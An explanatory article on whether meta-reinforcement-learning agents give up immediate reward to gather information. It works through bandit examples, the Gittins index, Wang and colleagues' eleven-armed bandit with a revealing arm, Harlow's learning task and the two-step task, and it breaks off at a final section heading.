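# Meta-reinforcement-learning agents that give up immediate reward to gather information

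## What it means for a trained agent to pay for information

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, that receives a numerical reward after each action it takes in an environment. Training makes actions that lead to higher total reward more frequent. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) applies this training to many related tasks, so that the agent can adapt to a new task of the same family from a little experience. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot cook working in kitchens where the pots and spices are kept in different places. A robot trained in one kitchen learns where things are in that kitchen, while a robot trained in many can learn how to find things in a kitchen it has never seen, for instance by opening every cabinet when it first comes in.

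Opening cabinets takes time that the robot could have spent cooking. In some experiments, trained agents make a similar trade by taking an action that yields less reward now but whose result lets them earn more later. But an agent can also pick up useful information through noise or habit, even if the information played no part in its choice. The two cases look much alike from outside, since both agents try new things and end up better informed. If an agent gives up reward to find something out, and gives up more when the information is worth more, is that enough to distinguish information-seeking from wandering?

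### Training across tasks, adapting within one

Meta-RL has an outer loop and an inner loop. The outer loop is the training process. It repeatedly draws a task from a distribution, lets the agent act in it for a while, and updates the weights of the agent's neural network to increase reward. The inner loop is whatever the network does within a single task to improve its performance.

In the experiments relevant here, the inner loop changes only the agent's memory. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. At every step, they gave the network its last action and the resulting reward as input. After training, they froze the weights, but each new result still changed the internal state, which changed the network's choices. The outer algorithm had in effect produced a second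 learning algorithm inside the network, with its own way of exploring.

Wang and colleagues first tested the network on bandits, which are problems with several options, called arms after the lever of a slot machine, each with its own unknown average reward. Nothing else changes from one pull to the next. They gave the network two arms, drew each arm's probability of giving a reward of 1 independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and allowed 100 pulls before resetting the network's memory and drawing two new arms. After 20,000 rounds, they tested the frozen network on new pairs. The best five of 100 training configurations lost less reward on average than two standard hand-designed algorithms, but more than the Gittins index, a way of scoring arms that is optimal for this kind of problem. The network performed at chance when the reward was not among its inputs.

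Papers in this field use the same words for different things, so this section uses the following definitions. A *task* is one environment from the training distribution, whose hidden features stay fixed while the agent works in it. An *episode* is one run from a start state to an end. A *lifetime* is all the steps an agent spends on one task before its memory is reset, and it may include many episodes. For example, *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) kept the network's memory across several episodes on the same task, erased it between tasks, and trained for the total reward of the whole lifetime. The *horizon* is the number of remaining choices in which the agent can still use information.

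In the bandit experiments of Duan and colleagues, the benefit of exploring depended on the number of pulls. With five arms and ten pulls, a greedy rule that always pulls the arm with the best record so far averaged 6.6 rewards, the Gittins index 6.6 and the trained network 6.7. With 500 pulls, the greedy rule averaged 380.6, the network 401.6 and the Gittins index 405.8. Exploring more than the greedy rule does gains almost nothing over ten pulls, so a good score over a short lifetime is not evidence that an agent explores on purpose.

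### Belief as part of the agent's situation

An agent in a new task does not know which task it has, and the standard mathematical treatment includes that uncertainty in the agent's state. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) gives a compact version, in which the full state is the pair (x, b). Here x is the agent's physical state, and b is its belief, which assigns each possible task a probability given everything the agent has seen. After each result, Bayes' rule multiplies each task's probability by the chance of that result under that task, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The pair (x, b) contains everything in the agent's history that is relevant to choosing well. A decision problem in this form is called *Bayes-adaptive*.

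The value of an action a then has two parts:

Q(x, b, a) = R(x, b, a) + E[V(x′, b′)]

R is the expected immediate reward, averaged over the possible tasks and weighted by the agent's belief. V is the most reward the agent can expect over the remaining steps, starting from its new state x′ and updated belief b′, and E averages over the action's possible results. The Bayes-optimal policy, or rule for choosing actions, takes the action with the largest sum at every step. No policy earns more reward on average over a lifetime, given that distribution of tasks.

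The greedy action is the one with the highest R. The *price* of any other action comes from the first part and is the greedy action's R minus its own. An action's *information value* comes from the second part and is the increase in expected later reward from knowing the action's result before choosing again. The greedy action can be informative too, so in a bandit the Bayes-optimal policy chooses another action only when that action's information value exceeds the greedy action's by at least the price.

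This comparison is straightforward in bandit tasks because pulling an arm changes only the agent's belief. In a maze, an action also moves the agent, so a later gain may come from being closer to the goal rather than from knowing where it is.

The equation has no separate term for knowledge, so a changed belief counts only through V, the reward still to come. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) contrasts reinforcement learning, where bits of information are a means to reward, with communication engineering, where the aim is to transmit them. According to *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019), the Bayes-optimal policy reduces its uncertainty "only insofar as it helps to maximise the expected return within the horizon".

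On the last step there is no later reward, so the best action is the greedy one, however much the agent still doesn't know. Information that could not change any later choice has no value, regardless of how many steps remain. For example, Beck and colleagues point out that the decorations on the wall of the robot's kitchen may help to identify the task but still be irrelevant to cooking.

### A safe arm and an unknown arm

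In a simple two-armed bandit, the safe arm gives a reward of 0.5 on every pull, and the agent knows this. There is a 0.3 probability that the unknown arm gives 1 on every pull; otherwise, it always gives 0. The agent can find out which by pulling the unknown arm once.

The unknown arm has an expected immediate reward of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the safe arm, so trying it gives up 0.2 in expectation. If the unknown arm turns out to yield 1, the agent stays with it; if it yields 0, the agent returns to the safe arm. Each later pull therefore yields 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 on average, so the information adds 0.15 in expected reward to every remaining pull.

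Over a lifetime of H pulls, the safe arm earns 0.5H. Trying the unknown arm first earns 0.3 + 0.65(H − 1), or 0.65H − 0.35.

| Pulls in the lifetime (H) | Safe arm throughout | Unknown arm first | Price | Information value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.15 | 0.20 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 64.65 | 0.20 | 14.85 |

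Trying pays from H = 3. The price is the same in every row and only the use of the information grows.

The example also shows how much immediate reward the agent should be willing to give up to try the unknown arm. Suppose the chance that the unknown arm yields 1 is p instead of 0.3, with p below one half. Trying it loses 0.5 − p in expected immediate reward, and the information is worth 0.5p for each later pull, so trying is worthwhile when H is greater than 1/p − 1. With three pulls, the agent should accept any loss below 0.25. With 100 pulls, it should accept a loss of up to about 0.49, nearly all of the safe arm's reward. If p is above one half, the unknown arm is already the greedy choice. An agent that tries it learns just as much but gives up nothing, so the try doesn't show whether the agent would sacrifice reward for information.

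How much reward an agent gives up for information depends on how its action compares with the alternatives, judged on the evidence it had so far. A low early score doesn't show that it gave anything up. Suppose an agent meets two unfamiliar arms, one that gives a reward nine times in ten and another that gives one once in ten, and happens to begin with the worse one. It earns little but has given up nothing, because the two arms were equally good on everything it had seen. Most bandit studies, including that of Wang and colleagues, report regret, which is the average reward of the best arm minus that of the chosen arm, summed over pulls. The regret for that first pull is 0.8, because regret is measured against someone who already knows the task.

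The two measures can even rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose the unknown arm in the example does give a reward of 1. An agent that tries it gives up 0.2 in expected immediate reward and has no regret, while an agent that stays with the safe arm gives up none, but its regret grows by 0.5 with every pull.

How much reward an agent appears to give up for information also depends on whose expectations are used to calculate it. A researcher can calculate expected rewards from the distribution of training tasks, but the trained network may have learned that distribution imperfectly. A pull that seems to trade reward for information may then just reflect a wrong estimate of the arm's reward.

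### Whether training produces the right trade

Nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal policy for a rich environment, because the number of beliefs an agent might come to hold grows exponentially with the number of steps. In a small worked example in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), it quadruples with each step. Meta-RL avoids this computation. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued on theoretical grounds that training a network with memory on sampled tasks leads to near-optimal Bayesian strategies, with the memory tracking whatever summary of the past is needed to determine the belief. For arms that either give a reward or do not, that summary is a count of successes and failures for each arm.

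Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using problems small enough to solve exactly, including two-armed bandits with 20 pulls. The trained networks earned virtually the same reward as the optimal agent. The researchers also fitted maps between the networks' internal states and the optimal agent's, in both directions, and found that the mapped states gave similar outputs. The reward result is stronger evidence here, because untrained networks often did about as well as trained ones when only the internal states were compared.

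Training can therefore produce an agent that makes the right trade between immediate reward and information, but it may not. In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) write that they know of no theorem guaranteeing that the training procedure finds the optimum, even for a network large enough to represent it. On the hardest bandit problem that Duan and colleagues tested, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, their network earned an average total reward of 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. When they trained the same architecture to imitate the index, it performed equally well, so the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning, not from what the network could represent.

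An agent can evidently achieve low regret while seldom giving up immediate reward for information. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) studied language models fine-tuned on bandits. Their regret fell, and they coped with lifetimes six times longer than those in training, but their policies were short-sighted and favoured exploitation. The paper attributes this to the training data, in which exploitative choices are far more common than exploratory ones and outweigh their effect.

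### What training charges for

Whether an agent has paid anything also depends on how its training counted the reward it passed up. Researchers count in three ways.

A cumulative-reward objective counts every reward in the agent's lifetime, including those earned or missed while exploring. Duan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both trained agents this way. An agent that tries the unknown arm loses 0.2 in expectation on that pull. Because training maximizes total reward, it will remove the habit unless later pulls make up the loss. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe how a policy may do worse in early attempts if what it learns there raises the total.

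A free-exploration objective counts only the returns after the first few episodes. Beck and colleagues write both objectives as one formula, the expected sum of returns from episode K to the end of the lifetime. K = 0 is the cumulative case, and a larger K gives the agent K free episodes. Exploring is always optimal in those episodes because their rewards don't count, and the agent can take risks that a cumulative objective would penalize. If such an agent walks past a reward to look at something else, it loses nothing under its training objective, though an observer may call that a sacrifice. The agent may still explore selectively because free episodes are few, but all it gives up by looking at one thing is the chance to look at another.

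The third way is to reward information itself. DREAM, a method in the survey by Beck and colleagues, rewards the exploring agent at each step for improving its guess about the task, minus a small constant. Grigsby and colleagues add a bonus for novelty within a lifetime and another for errors in predicting the environment. An agent trained this way may give up task reward and receive enough bonus to make up for the loss. Its behaviour then reflects how the designer weighted the bonus against the task reward. Beck and colleagues warn that these rewards can encourage more exploration than the task needs, and some designers shrink them to zero during training so that only the task reward remains.

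Only the cumulative objective, then, makes forgone reward a cost that the agent's training had to justify by later reward.

### Exploring without weighing the information

Psychologists divide exploration into two kinds. *Directed exploration* means choosing an option because it is more informative, for example because the agent has seen less of it. *Random exploration* means injecting some randomness into the decision, as *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) describes it, so that the agent sometimes chooses options it favours less.

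Two standard algorithms help to show that directed exploration need not seek information for its use, and that random exploration need not be aimless. Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) methods, which are directed, add a bonus to each arm's estimated payoff and pull the arm with the highest total. The bonus is larger the less the agent has tried the arm. In the version that Duan and colleagues used, it depends on how many pulls have gone by and how many the arm has had, not on how many pulls remain. A researcher can still tune the size of the bonus to suit a given lifetime, as Duan and colleagues did.

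*Thompson sampling* draws one hypothesis about the task at random, in proportion to current belief, and acts as if it were true. In the safe-arm example, it would draw "the unknown arm gives a reward of 1" three times in ten and pull that arm. It would do this equally often with one pull left, when the information is worthless, and with 100 pulls left, when the information is worth 14.85. Beck and colleagues show the same weakness in their robot cook, which has to find a stove somewhere along a curved counter. The optimal robot walks along the counter until it finds the stove. A robot using Thompson sampling guesses a spot, walks straight to it, and guesses another in the next episode. It eventually finds the stove, but it makes every trip to try to cook, not to gather information.

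Variability in choices sometimes serves a purpose. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) notes that random exploration, like directed exploration, increases when exploring is more valuable. The amount of noise in choices can therefore depend on the horizon.

An agent can explore even when its training ignores later reward. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) fine-tuned a language model to estimate the value of each arm of a three-armed bandit from the history of pulls, and had it choose the arm with the highest estimate. In one version they set the weight on all later pulls to zero, so that training counted only the reward of the current pull. This gave the agent no reason to give up immediate reward for information. It still explored, varying its choices widely at first and settling as results came in, and its performance did not drop appreciably.

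Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the network's estimates shift with accidental details of the history, so each estimate acts like a random draw from the plausible values, and the agent approximates Thompson sampling without being designed to. They call this pseudo-Thompson sampling and say the mechanism lacks a theoretical basis. Its limits show in a gridworld, where an agent must find its way to a goal over many steps. On a scale where 0 is a random agent and 1 a perfect one, the version with no weight on later episodes scored 0.41, and the version with weight on them scored 0.67.

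They mostly measured exploration by total reward, which cannot show whether an agent gave up reward to gain information. A sharper test keeps the immediate reward given up fixed and varies the value of the information. An agent that explores to use the information later will choose the unknown arm over the safe one when three pulls remain, but not when two remain. Thompson sampling chooses the unknown arm 30% of the time in both cases.

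## A bandit with one low-paying arm that reveals the best one

In an ordinary bandit, an agent can learn about an arm only by pulling it, so the arms worth investigating are also the ones that might pay best. An agent that tries an unfamiliar arm may be seeking information or just hoping for a high payout. Wang and colleagues separated these two motives by adding an arm that can never pay best but whose payout reveals which arm does.

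### Eleven arms and five pulls

Their bandit has eleven arms, each of which pays a fixed amount within an episode. One of the first ten arms is the target and pays 5, while the other nine pay 1. The eleventh arm pays a tenth of the target arm's number, from 0.1 to 1, so a payout of 0.2 means that arm 2 pays 5. The researchers picked a new target at random for every episode, allowed five pulls, and then reset the network's memory, so an episode here is also a lifetime.

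The agent was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with 48 units. At each step it received its last action, the resulting reward and the current step number, and it produced a probability for each arm. The researchers gave it the reward in one-hot form, with a separate input for each possible payout, to make learning easier. The network needed the last action to interpret the reward, because a payout of 1 from arm 11 means that arm 10 is the target, while a payout of 1 from any other arm only rules that arm out.

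Wang and colleagues trained the network with advantage actor-critic. In this method, the network also predicts its future reward, and training makes an action more likely when the rewards that follow exceed the prediction. They discounted rewards by a factor of 0.8 per step, so a reward four pulls away was weighted by about 0.41. They also added an entropy bonus, which encourages the network to spread its choices over many arms, and lowered its weight from 1 to 0 over the course of training.

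Early in training, the bonus kept the network trying arm 11 before it could use that arm's payout to identify the best arm. The bonus was zero by the end of training, so a habit of pulling arm 11 had to be worthwhile in ordinary reward alone.

The trained network pulled arm 11 once, at the start of the episode, and then pulled the target on every remaining step.

### What the first pull costs and what it earns

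Before the first pull, each of the ten ordinary arms has a one-in-ten chance of being the target, so its expected reward is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. The informative arm's reward is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, which averages 0.55. Pulling it therefore gives up an expected immediate reward of 1.4 − 0.55 = 0.85.

An agent that pulls the revealing arm first earns 5 on every later pull, for an average total of 0.55 + 5(H − 1) over an episode of H pulls. An agent can instead try the ordinary arms one by one and stay with the target once it finds it. It has found the target by pull t with probability t/10, so pull t yields 1 + 0.4t on average. For H up to 10, the average total over H pulls is 0.2H² + 1.2H.

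| Pulls in the episode (H) | Informative arm first | Search only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.40 | −0.85 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 3.20 | +2.35 |
| 3 | 10.55 | 5.40 | +5.15 |
| 5 | 20.55 | 11.00 | +9.55 |
| 10 | 45.55 | 32.00 | +13.55 |

With only one pull, an ordinary arm is the best choice, but with two or more it is better to pull the informative arm first. The advantage is large at the five pulls that Wang and colleagues used. Knowing the target raises the expected reward of each of the four later pulls from 1.4 to 5, a total gain of 14.4. Searching for the target among the ordinary arms also produces information, but this adds only 4, because a search earns 11 over the five pulls and blind pulls would earn 7. Pulling the informative arm first would therefore be worthwhile even if it meant giving up as much as 10.4 in immediate reward, about twelve times what it actually gives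 up. It is still better when rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.8 per step, earning 12.36 compared with 6.81 for searching.

So the network did give up expected immediate reward, and its cumulative-reward objective included that loss. But the information was worth so much more than the lost reward that even an agent that judged its value very poorly should have pulled the informative arm. The experiment therefore can't show how precisely the network weighs information against immediate reward.

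### Why standard algorithms don't use the arm

Thompson sampling never pulls the informative arm, even with the correct prior, because under every hypothesis it could draw, some ordinary arm pays 5, while the informative arm pays at most 1. It therefore carries out the search in the table, ruling out one arm per miss, and earns 11 on average over five pulls.

UCB did worse in the experiment. It begins by pulling every arm once, because an untried arm gets an unlimited bonus, and it continues even after it finds the target. With eleven arms and five pulls, it never finishes this round. If it goes through the arms in random order, it earns about 6.6, no more than an agent that picks arms at random. If it pulls the informative arm, it uses the payout only to estimate that arm's value and learns nothing about the other ten.

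Wang and colleagues took the idea from Russo and Van Roy (2014), whose *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* describes a bandit with K ordinary actions and one revealing action. One ordinary action gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. The revealing action gives 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the winning action. Russo and Van Roy pointed out that both Thompson sampling and a UCB rule that uses the problem's structure avoid the revealing action, because both select only actions that might be best. The expected regret of both algorithms grows in proportion to K.

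Information-directed sampling, the alternative that Russo and Van Roy proposed, does choose it. For the next action, the method picks the probability distribution over actions with the lowest ratio of squared expected regret to expected information about which action is best. In the eleven-armed bandit, the informative arm has an expected regret of 4.45 and yields 3.32 bits, for a ratio of about 6. An ordinary arm has an expected regret of 3.6 and yields 0.47 bits, for a ratio of about 28. Information-directed sampling would therefore start with the informative arm, as the trained network did.

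However, the ratio doesn't depend on how many pulls remain. Russo and Van Roy designed the method for long horizons, where the best choice changes little from one step to the next. If the target were still unknown on the last pull of an episode, the method would give up 0.85 in reward for information it couldn't use.

Russo and Van Roy also discuss the knowledge gradient, a rule that does count the remaining pulls. An action's score is its expected immediate reward plus the number of later pulls times the amount by which observing its result once is expected to improve the best available choice. In the eleven-armed bandit with n later pulls, the informative arm scores 0.55 + 3.6n and an ordinary arm 1.4 + 0.4n. The rule therefore picks an ordinary arm when n is 0 and the informative arm when n is 1 or more, which is correct in both cases. It fails in other problems because it assigns no value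 to an observation that is useful only in combination with others. Russo and Van Roy give an example with two arms in which no single result could change the preferred arm, so the rule never picks the uncertain one, however many pulls remain.

Choosing a revealing action doesn't always mean giving up expected immediate reward, though. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) ran Russo and Van Roy's example with ten ordinary actions, using language models prompted to carry out each algorithm's steps. Over ten trials, the information-directed agent took the revealing action at once and then the best one, and the Thompson-sampling agent didn't. They describe this as a willingness to choose suboptimal actions for information. The revealing action is suboptimal in hindsight, and so incurs regret, because its reward is always less than 1. But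 its expected reward before the first choice is about 0.146, against 0.1 for any ordinary action, so a purely greedy agent that knew the rules would choose it too. The same is true whenever this example has four or more ordinary actions.

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by having the losing arms give a reward of 1 instead of 0. So did Lu and colleagues, who used a revealing action that gives no reward. They found that hand-designed agents that seek information about the best action will choose the revealing action, even in a second version where the agent had to travel through several states to reach the information.

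### Ordinary bandits and the Gittins index

The eleven-armed bandit was the third of four bandit experiments in the paper. In the first, which had two independent arms, the network beat two algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB. The paper's other tasks include a two-step decision problem and a version of a learning test that Harlow gave to monkeys.

In the second experiment, the two arms' reward probabilities always summed to one, so either arm gave equally strong evidence about both, and an agent lost nothing by always choosing the one that looked better. Networks trained on such pairs did about as well as the Gittins index. The fourth experiment kept this symmetry but let the probabilities change during the episode, slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. The network had lower regret than Thompson sampling, UCB and a standard learning rule with a fixed learning rate. Its choices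 fitted a higher learning rate when the probabilities changed quickly. The network had therefore adapted how fast it revised its estimates, but the experiment did not test whether it would give up reward to improve them.

With independent arms, an agent may have reason to give up immediate reward, because the greedy arm might be one it already knows well, while a less promising arm might turn out to be better. Duan and colleagues tested this kind of bandit at several sizes. The average total rewards for 10 and 50 arms were as follows.

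| Arms | Pulls | Greedy | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 10 | 500 | 395.0 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 50 | 10 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 100 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 | 500 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

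The network beat Thompson sampling in all six settings, but with 500 pulls it fell behind both UCB and the Gittins index. Thompson sampling did much worse than the greedy rule with 50 arms and 100 pulls, because it kept trying new arms when it had too few pulls left to benefit from them. The network avoided that mistake. Its score also suggests that it found better arms than the greedy rule did, but it isn't evidence that the network gave up expected reward to find them.

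The Gittins index scores each arm using only that arm's record. The score is the guaranteed payment per pull that would leave a player indifferent between taking the payment forever and trying the arm with the option of switching to the payment later. An uncertain arm scores above its expected reward because the player can drop it if its rewards turn out to be low.

The unknown arm from the earlier example has a 0.3 chance of always paying 1. If each later reward counts for a fraction γ of the one before, the arm's index is 0.3/(1 − 0.7γ). This is 0.3 when γ is 0, 0.81 when γ is 0.9, and 0.98 when γ is 0.99. A player whose safe arm pays 0.5 should therefore try the unknown arm when γ is 0.9 or 0.99, but not when it is 0. Because the index includes the value of the information, always pulling the arm with the highest index makes the right trade-off between immediate reward and information.

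The Gittins index is optimal only for independent arms and an endless, discounted series of pulls, although Wang and colleagues describe it as optimal for a finite number. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017), which repeated Duan and colleagues' settings with a newer network, notes that a trained network can outperform the index over short runs by exploiting sooner. Mikulik and colleagues trained near-optimal networks on a smaller bandit, so the shortfall at 500 pulls is not a general limit of meta-RL.

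The Gittins index scores each arm on its own record alone. The informative arm can never score above 1, while an untried ordinary arm scores at least 1.4, so a player following the index would ignore the arm that reveals which one is best. The trained network did better in this task because it had learned how the arms were related, which neither the index nor UCB takes into account.

### A fixed rule would do as well

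The informative arm was arm 11 in every episode, and every episode had five pulls. An agent could therefore get a perfect score by pulling arm 11 first and then pulling the arm it points to. Pulling arm 11 first requires no estimate of what the information is worth. It doesn't require memory either, because the network received the step number as an input and could have learned to pull arm 11 on the first step.

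The network clearly used the information, because to pull the target arm on step two, it had to choose a different arm for each of ten payouts. It is still unclear whether its decision to get the information depended on that later use.

A better network wouldn't have settled the matter, because the agent starts every episode with the same belief, options and time remaining. Even the Bayes-optimal policy therefore makes the same first choice every time. However many episodes the researchers ran, they observed only one decision about whether to give up immediate reward for information. Several quite different rules lead to that decision, but they would lead to different choices if the agent had only one pull.

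| Rule | First pull, five pulls left | First pull, one pull left |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | ordinary arm | ordinary arm |
| Thompson sampling | ordinary arm | ordinary arm |
| Information-directed sampling | informative arm | informative arm |
| Always start with arm 11 | informative arm | informative arm |
| Knowledge gradient | informative arm | ordinary arm |
| Bayes-optimal policy | informative arm | ordinary arm |
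| Trained network | informative arm | not tested |

The fixed rule could itself be called instrumental, since training would have removed it if it had not increased reward. This is a good reason to think the network did not pull arm 11 by accident. But then training, not the network during the test, weighed the lost reward against the value of the information. An agent that seeks information instrumentally should also give up more reward when the information is more useful. The experiment did not test this, because it never varied how useful the information was.

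Another result in the same paper gives some reason to suspect a fixed habit. Networks that Wang and colleagues trained on linked pairs of arms did worse on independent arms than networks trained on independent arms. The networks trained on linked arms had apparently learned to rely on the link and kept doing so when it was absent. A network trained with an arm 11 that was always informative might likewise keep pulling it after it stopped being informative.

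### The missing controls

Three changes to the task would test this, and Wang and colleagues report none of them.

The most direct test is an episode with only one pull. Information is useless there, so an agent that gives up reward for information only when it is useful should choose an ordinary arm and earn 1.4 instead of 0.55. Stopping the existing network after one pull wouldn't be a fair test, because nothing in its input would indicate that the episode was short. A fair test would require training a network on episodes of different lengths and giving it the length at the start of each one.

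They could also move the informative arm between episodes and mark its position with a signal. This would rule out a habit tied to arm 11, though not the slightly more general habit of always pulling the marked arm first.

In the third control, the low-paying arm would reveal nothing in some episodes, with its payout drawn at random from the same ten values. The agent would again need to be told this before choosing, because otherwise even a Bayes-optimal agent that had met only informative arms would pull it once, and that pull would not be evidence of a flaw. If a warned agent still pulled the arm, it would be acting out of habit, since it would give up 0.85 in immediate reward on average and learn nothing useful.

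No later study seems to have run these controls on this bandit. The closest is by Rentschler and Roberts, who varied how often the arms of a three-armed bandit changed. On their scale from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect), the agent scored 0.70 when the arms lasted for 30 pulls on average, 0.33 when they lasted for 3, and 0.04 when they lasted for 1. They attribute the decline to a loss of exploration, but scores would fall even if the agent explored as much as before, because information about arms is useless when they are about to change. Thompson sampling's score also fell over the same range, from 0.61 to −0.07, even though it ignores the horizon. The bandit also had no informative arm with a low reward, so the scores don't show whether the agent became less willing to give up reward.

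In *Differentiable Bandit Exploration*, Boutilier, Hsu and colleagues (2020) included a low-paying arm that reveals the best one, but their trained networks did not pull it. Their bandit had two equally likely versions. Arm 1 gave a reward with probability 0.6 in the first version and 0.2 in the second. Arms 2 and 3 had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 in the first version and 0.7 and 0.9 in the second, and all other arms had a probability of 0.7 in both. Boutilier and colleagues note that an agent can tell which version it faces by pulling arm 1. Their trained LSTM policies pulled only arms 2 and 3, the two that could be best.

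The networks may have been right, though this looks like the opposite of the DeepMind result. Arm 1 has an expected reward of 0.4, compared with 0.8 for arm 2 or 3, so pulling it gives up 0.4. One pull of arm 1 also yields only about 0.12 bits of information about which version the agent is in. Three pulls of arm 2 yield about 0.13 bits and sacrifice no expected reward at the outset, because no other arm has a higher one. The 200 pulls for which the researchers trained these policies left plenty of time to learn the slower way.

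The two experiments therefore fit an agent that gives up immediate reward when the information is worth far more than the reward lost, and declines when it can learn the same thing by giving up less. They also fit the possibility that each network simply learned a habit suited to the one bandit it trained on. Boutilier and colleagues' networks might have ignored arm 1 because pulling it gave up too much reward for what it revealed, or because they never learned to use it during training. Changing arm 1 so that the payout from a single pull identifies the best arm, while keeping the reward given up per pull the same, would help to separate these explanations.

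## Harlow's learning task and the two-step task

An agent can also learn a lot from a choice without giving up any reward. As an example, Wang and colleagues' 2016 paper simulated an experiment that the psychologist Harry Harlow ran on monkeys in 1949.

### Learning from a single trial

Harlow put two unfamiliar objects in front of a monkey. One covered a well with food in it, and the other an empty well. The monkey chose an object and ate the food if there was any. Harlow then shuffled the objects' left and right positions, kept the food under the same object, and let the monkey choose again. After six trials he brought out two new objects.

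According to Medin (1972), the monkeys worked through 344 of these problems. In the first eight, they chose correctly on 52% of second trials, barely better than guessing, and improved only gradually over the later trials of each problem. By the last problems, they did nearly all their learning between the first trial and the second. They never got better at the first trial, because nothing about a new object shows whether it hides food. Medin writes that this trial "functions solely as an information trial".

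The simulated version shows the network a small screen, and the network can turn its view left or right. It first earns a reward of 0.2 by keeping its view centred on a cross. Two photographs then appear, and the network selects one by turning to centre it in its view. Throughout an episode, choosing one photograph gives a reward of +1 and choosing the other gives −1, while their positions vary at random. An episode lasts up to ten trials. Wang and colleagues tested the network with its weights frozen, using photographs that had not appeared in training.

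From the second trial on, the trained network always selected the rewarding photograph, whichever one it had selected first. Training did not reliably reach this level. With the best settings, 43% of runs performed at ceiling when the network had two stacked recurrent layers, compared with 26% when it had one.

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick repeated the simulation with six trials per episode. Fourteen of their 50 networks reached maximum performance. The networks spent much of early training learning to face the screen and look at the cross. The successful ones then improved much as Harlow's monkeys had.

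They also trained networks on a variant in which the unrewarded photograph was new on every trial, to check that the networks were not relying on a simpler strategy. The networks did just as well, but this variant has its own shortcut. Only the rewarded photograph reappears, so an agent can choose whichever one it recognises and ignore the rewards. The 2016 paper mentions a harder variant without this shortcut, in which one photograph reappears on every trial but may be either the rewarded or the unrewarded one. The same kind of network solved that variant too, so it must have used the result of its earlier choice.

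### What the first choice costs

Before the first trial, each photograph is equally likely to be the good one, so selecting either has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. The agent therefore gives up no expected reward on that trial, whichever it selects. Selecting either also reveals which one is good, which raises the expected reward of each of the nine later trials from 0 to 1, a total gain of 9.

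An agent that placed no value on information would act the same way on the first trial and learn just as much. Harlow's task therefore shows that a trained network can learn from one result, but not that it would give up immediate reward to see that result. No agent could have avoided the first trial's average regret of 1.

With a small change to the task, the agent would have to give up expected reward on its first choice to learn which photograph is good. Researchers could let the agent skip a trial for no reward and lower the bad photograph's reward from −1 to −3. Trying an unknown photograph would then have an expected immediate reward of −1 and would be worthwhile only in episodes of more than two trials.

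### A test for planning

In 2011, the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task to distinguish two ways of learning from reward. *Model-free* learning stores a value for each action and adjusts it according to the reward that follows. *Model-based* learning stores what each action leads to and uses this to plan when choosing.

In the version of the two-step task that Wang and colleagues used in 2016, the agent starts each trial by choosing between two actions. Action 1 leads to state A with probability 0.75 and to state B with probability 0.25, and action 2 does the reverse. One state gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other does so with probability 0.1. The researchers chose the better state at random for each episode of ten trials but kept the transition probabilities the same throughout training and testing.

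Trials with a rare transition are the informative ones. Suppose the agent chooses action 1, lands in B by chance, and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner credits action 1 and repeats it. A planner infers that B is probably the better state and switches to action 2, which usually leads there. If this was the first trial, the planner is right to switch, because the probability that B is the better state is now 0.9, which gives action 2 an expected reward of 0.66, compared with 0.34 for action 1.

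Researchers therefore calculate the *stay probability*, which is how often an agent repeats its first-step action, separately for each combination of transition and reward.

| Previous trial | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | tends to repeat | tends to repeat |
| Rare transition, reward | tends to repeat | tends to switch |
| Common transition, no reward | tends to switch | tends to switch |
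| Rare transition, no reward | tends to switch | tends to repeat |

Wang and colleagues trained the network with a model-free method in the outer loop, but the trained network's choices followed the planner's pattern. The inner loop it had learned was apparently model-based.

Like Harlow's task, this version never requires the agent to give up reward for information. A reward in A and a missing reward in B are equally strong evidence that A is better, so the greedy action is always best, as in the bandit with linked arms.

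### Simpler strategies with the same pattern

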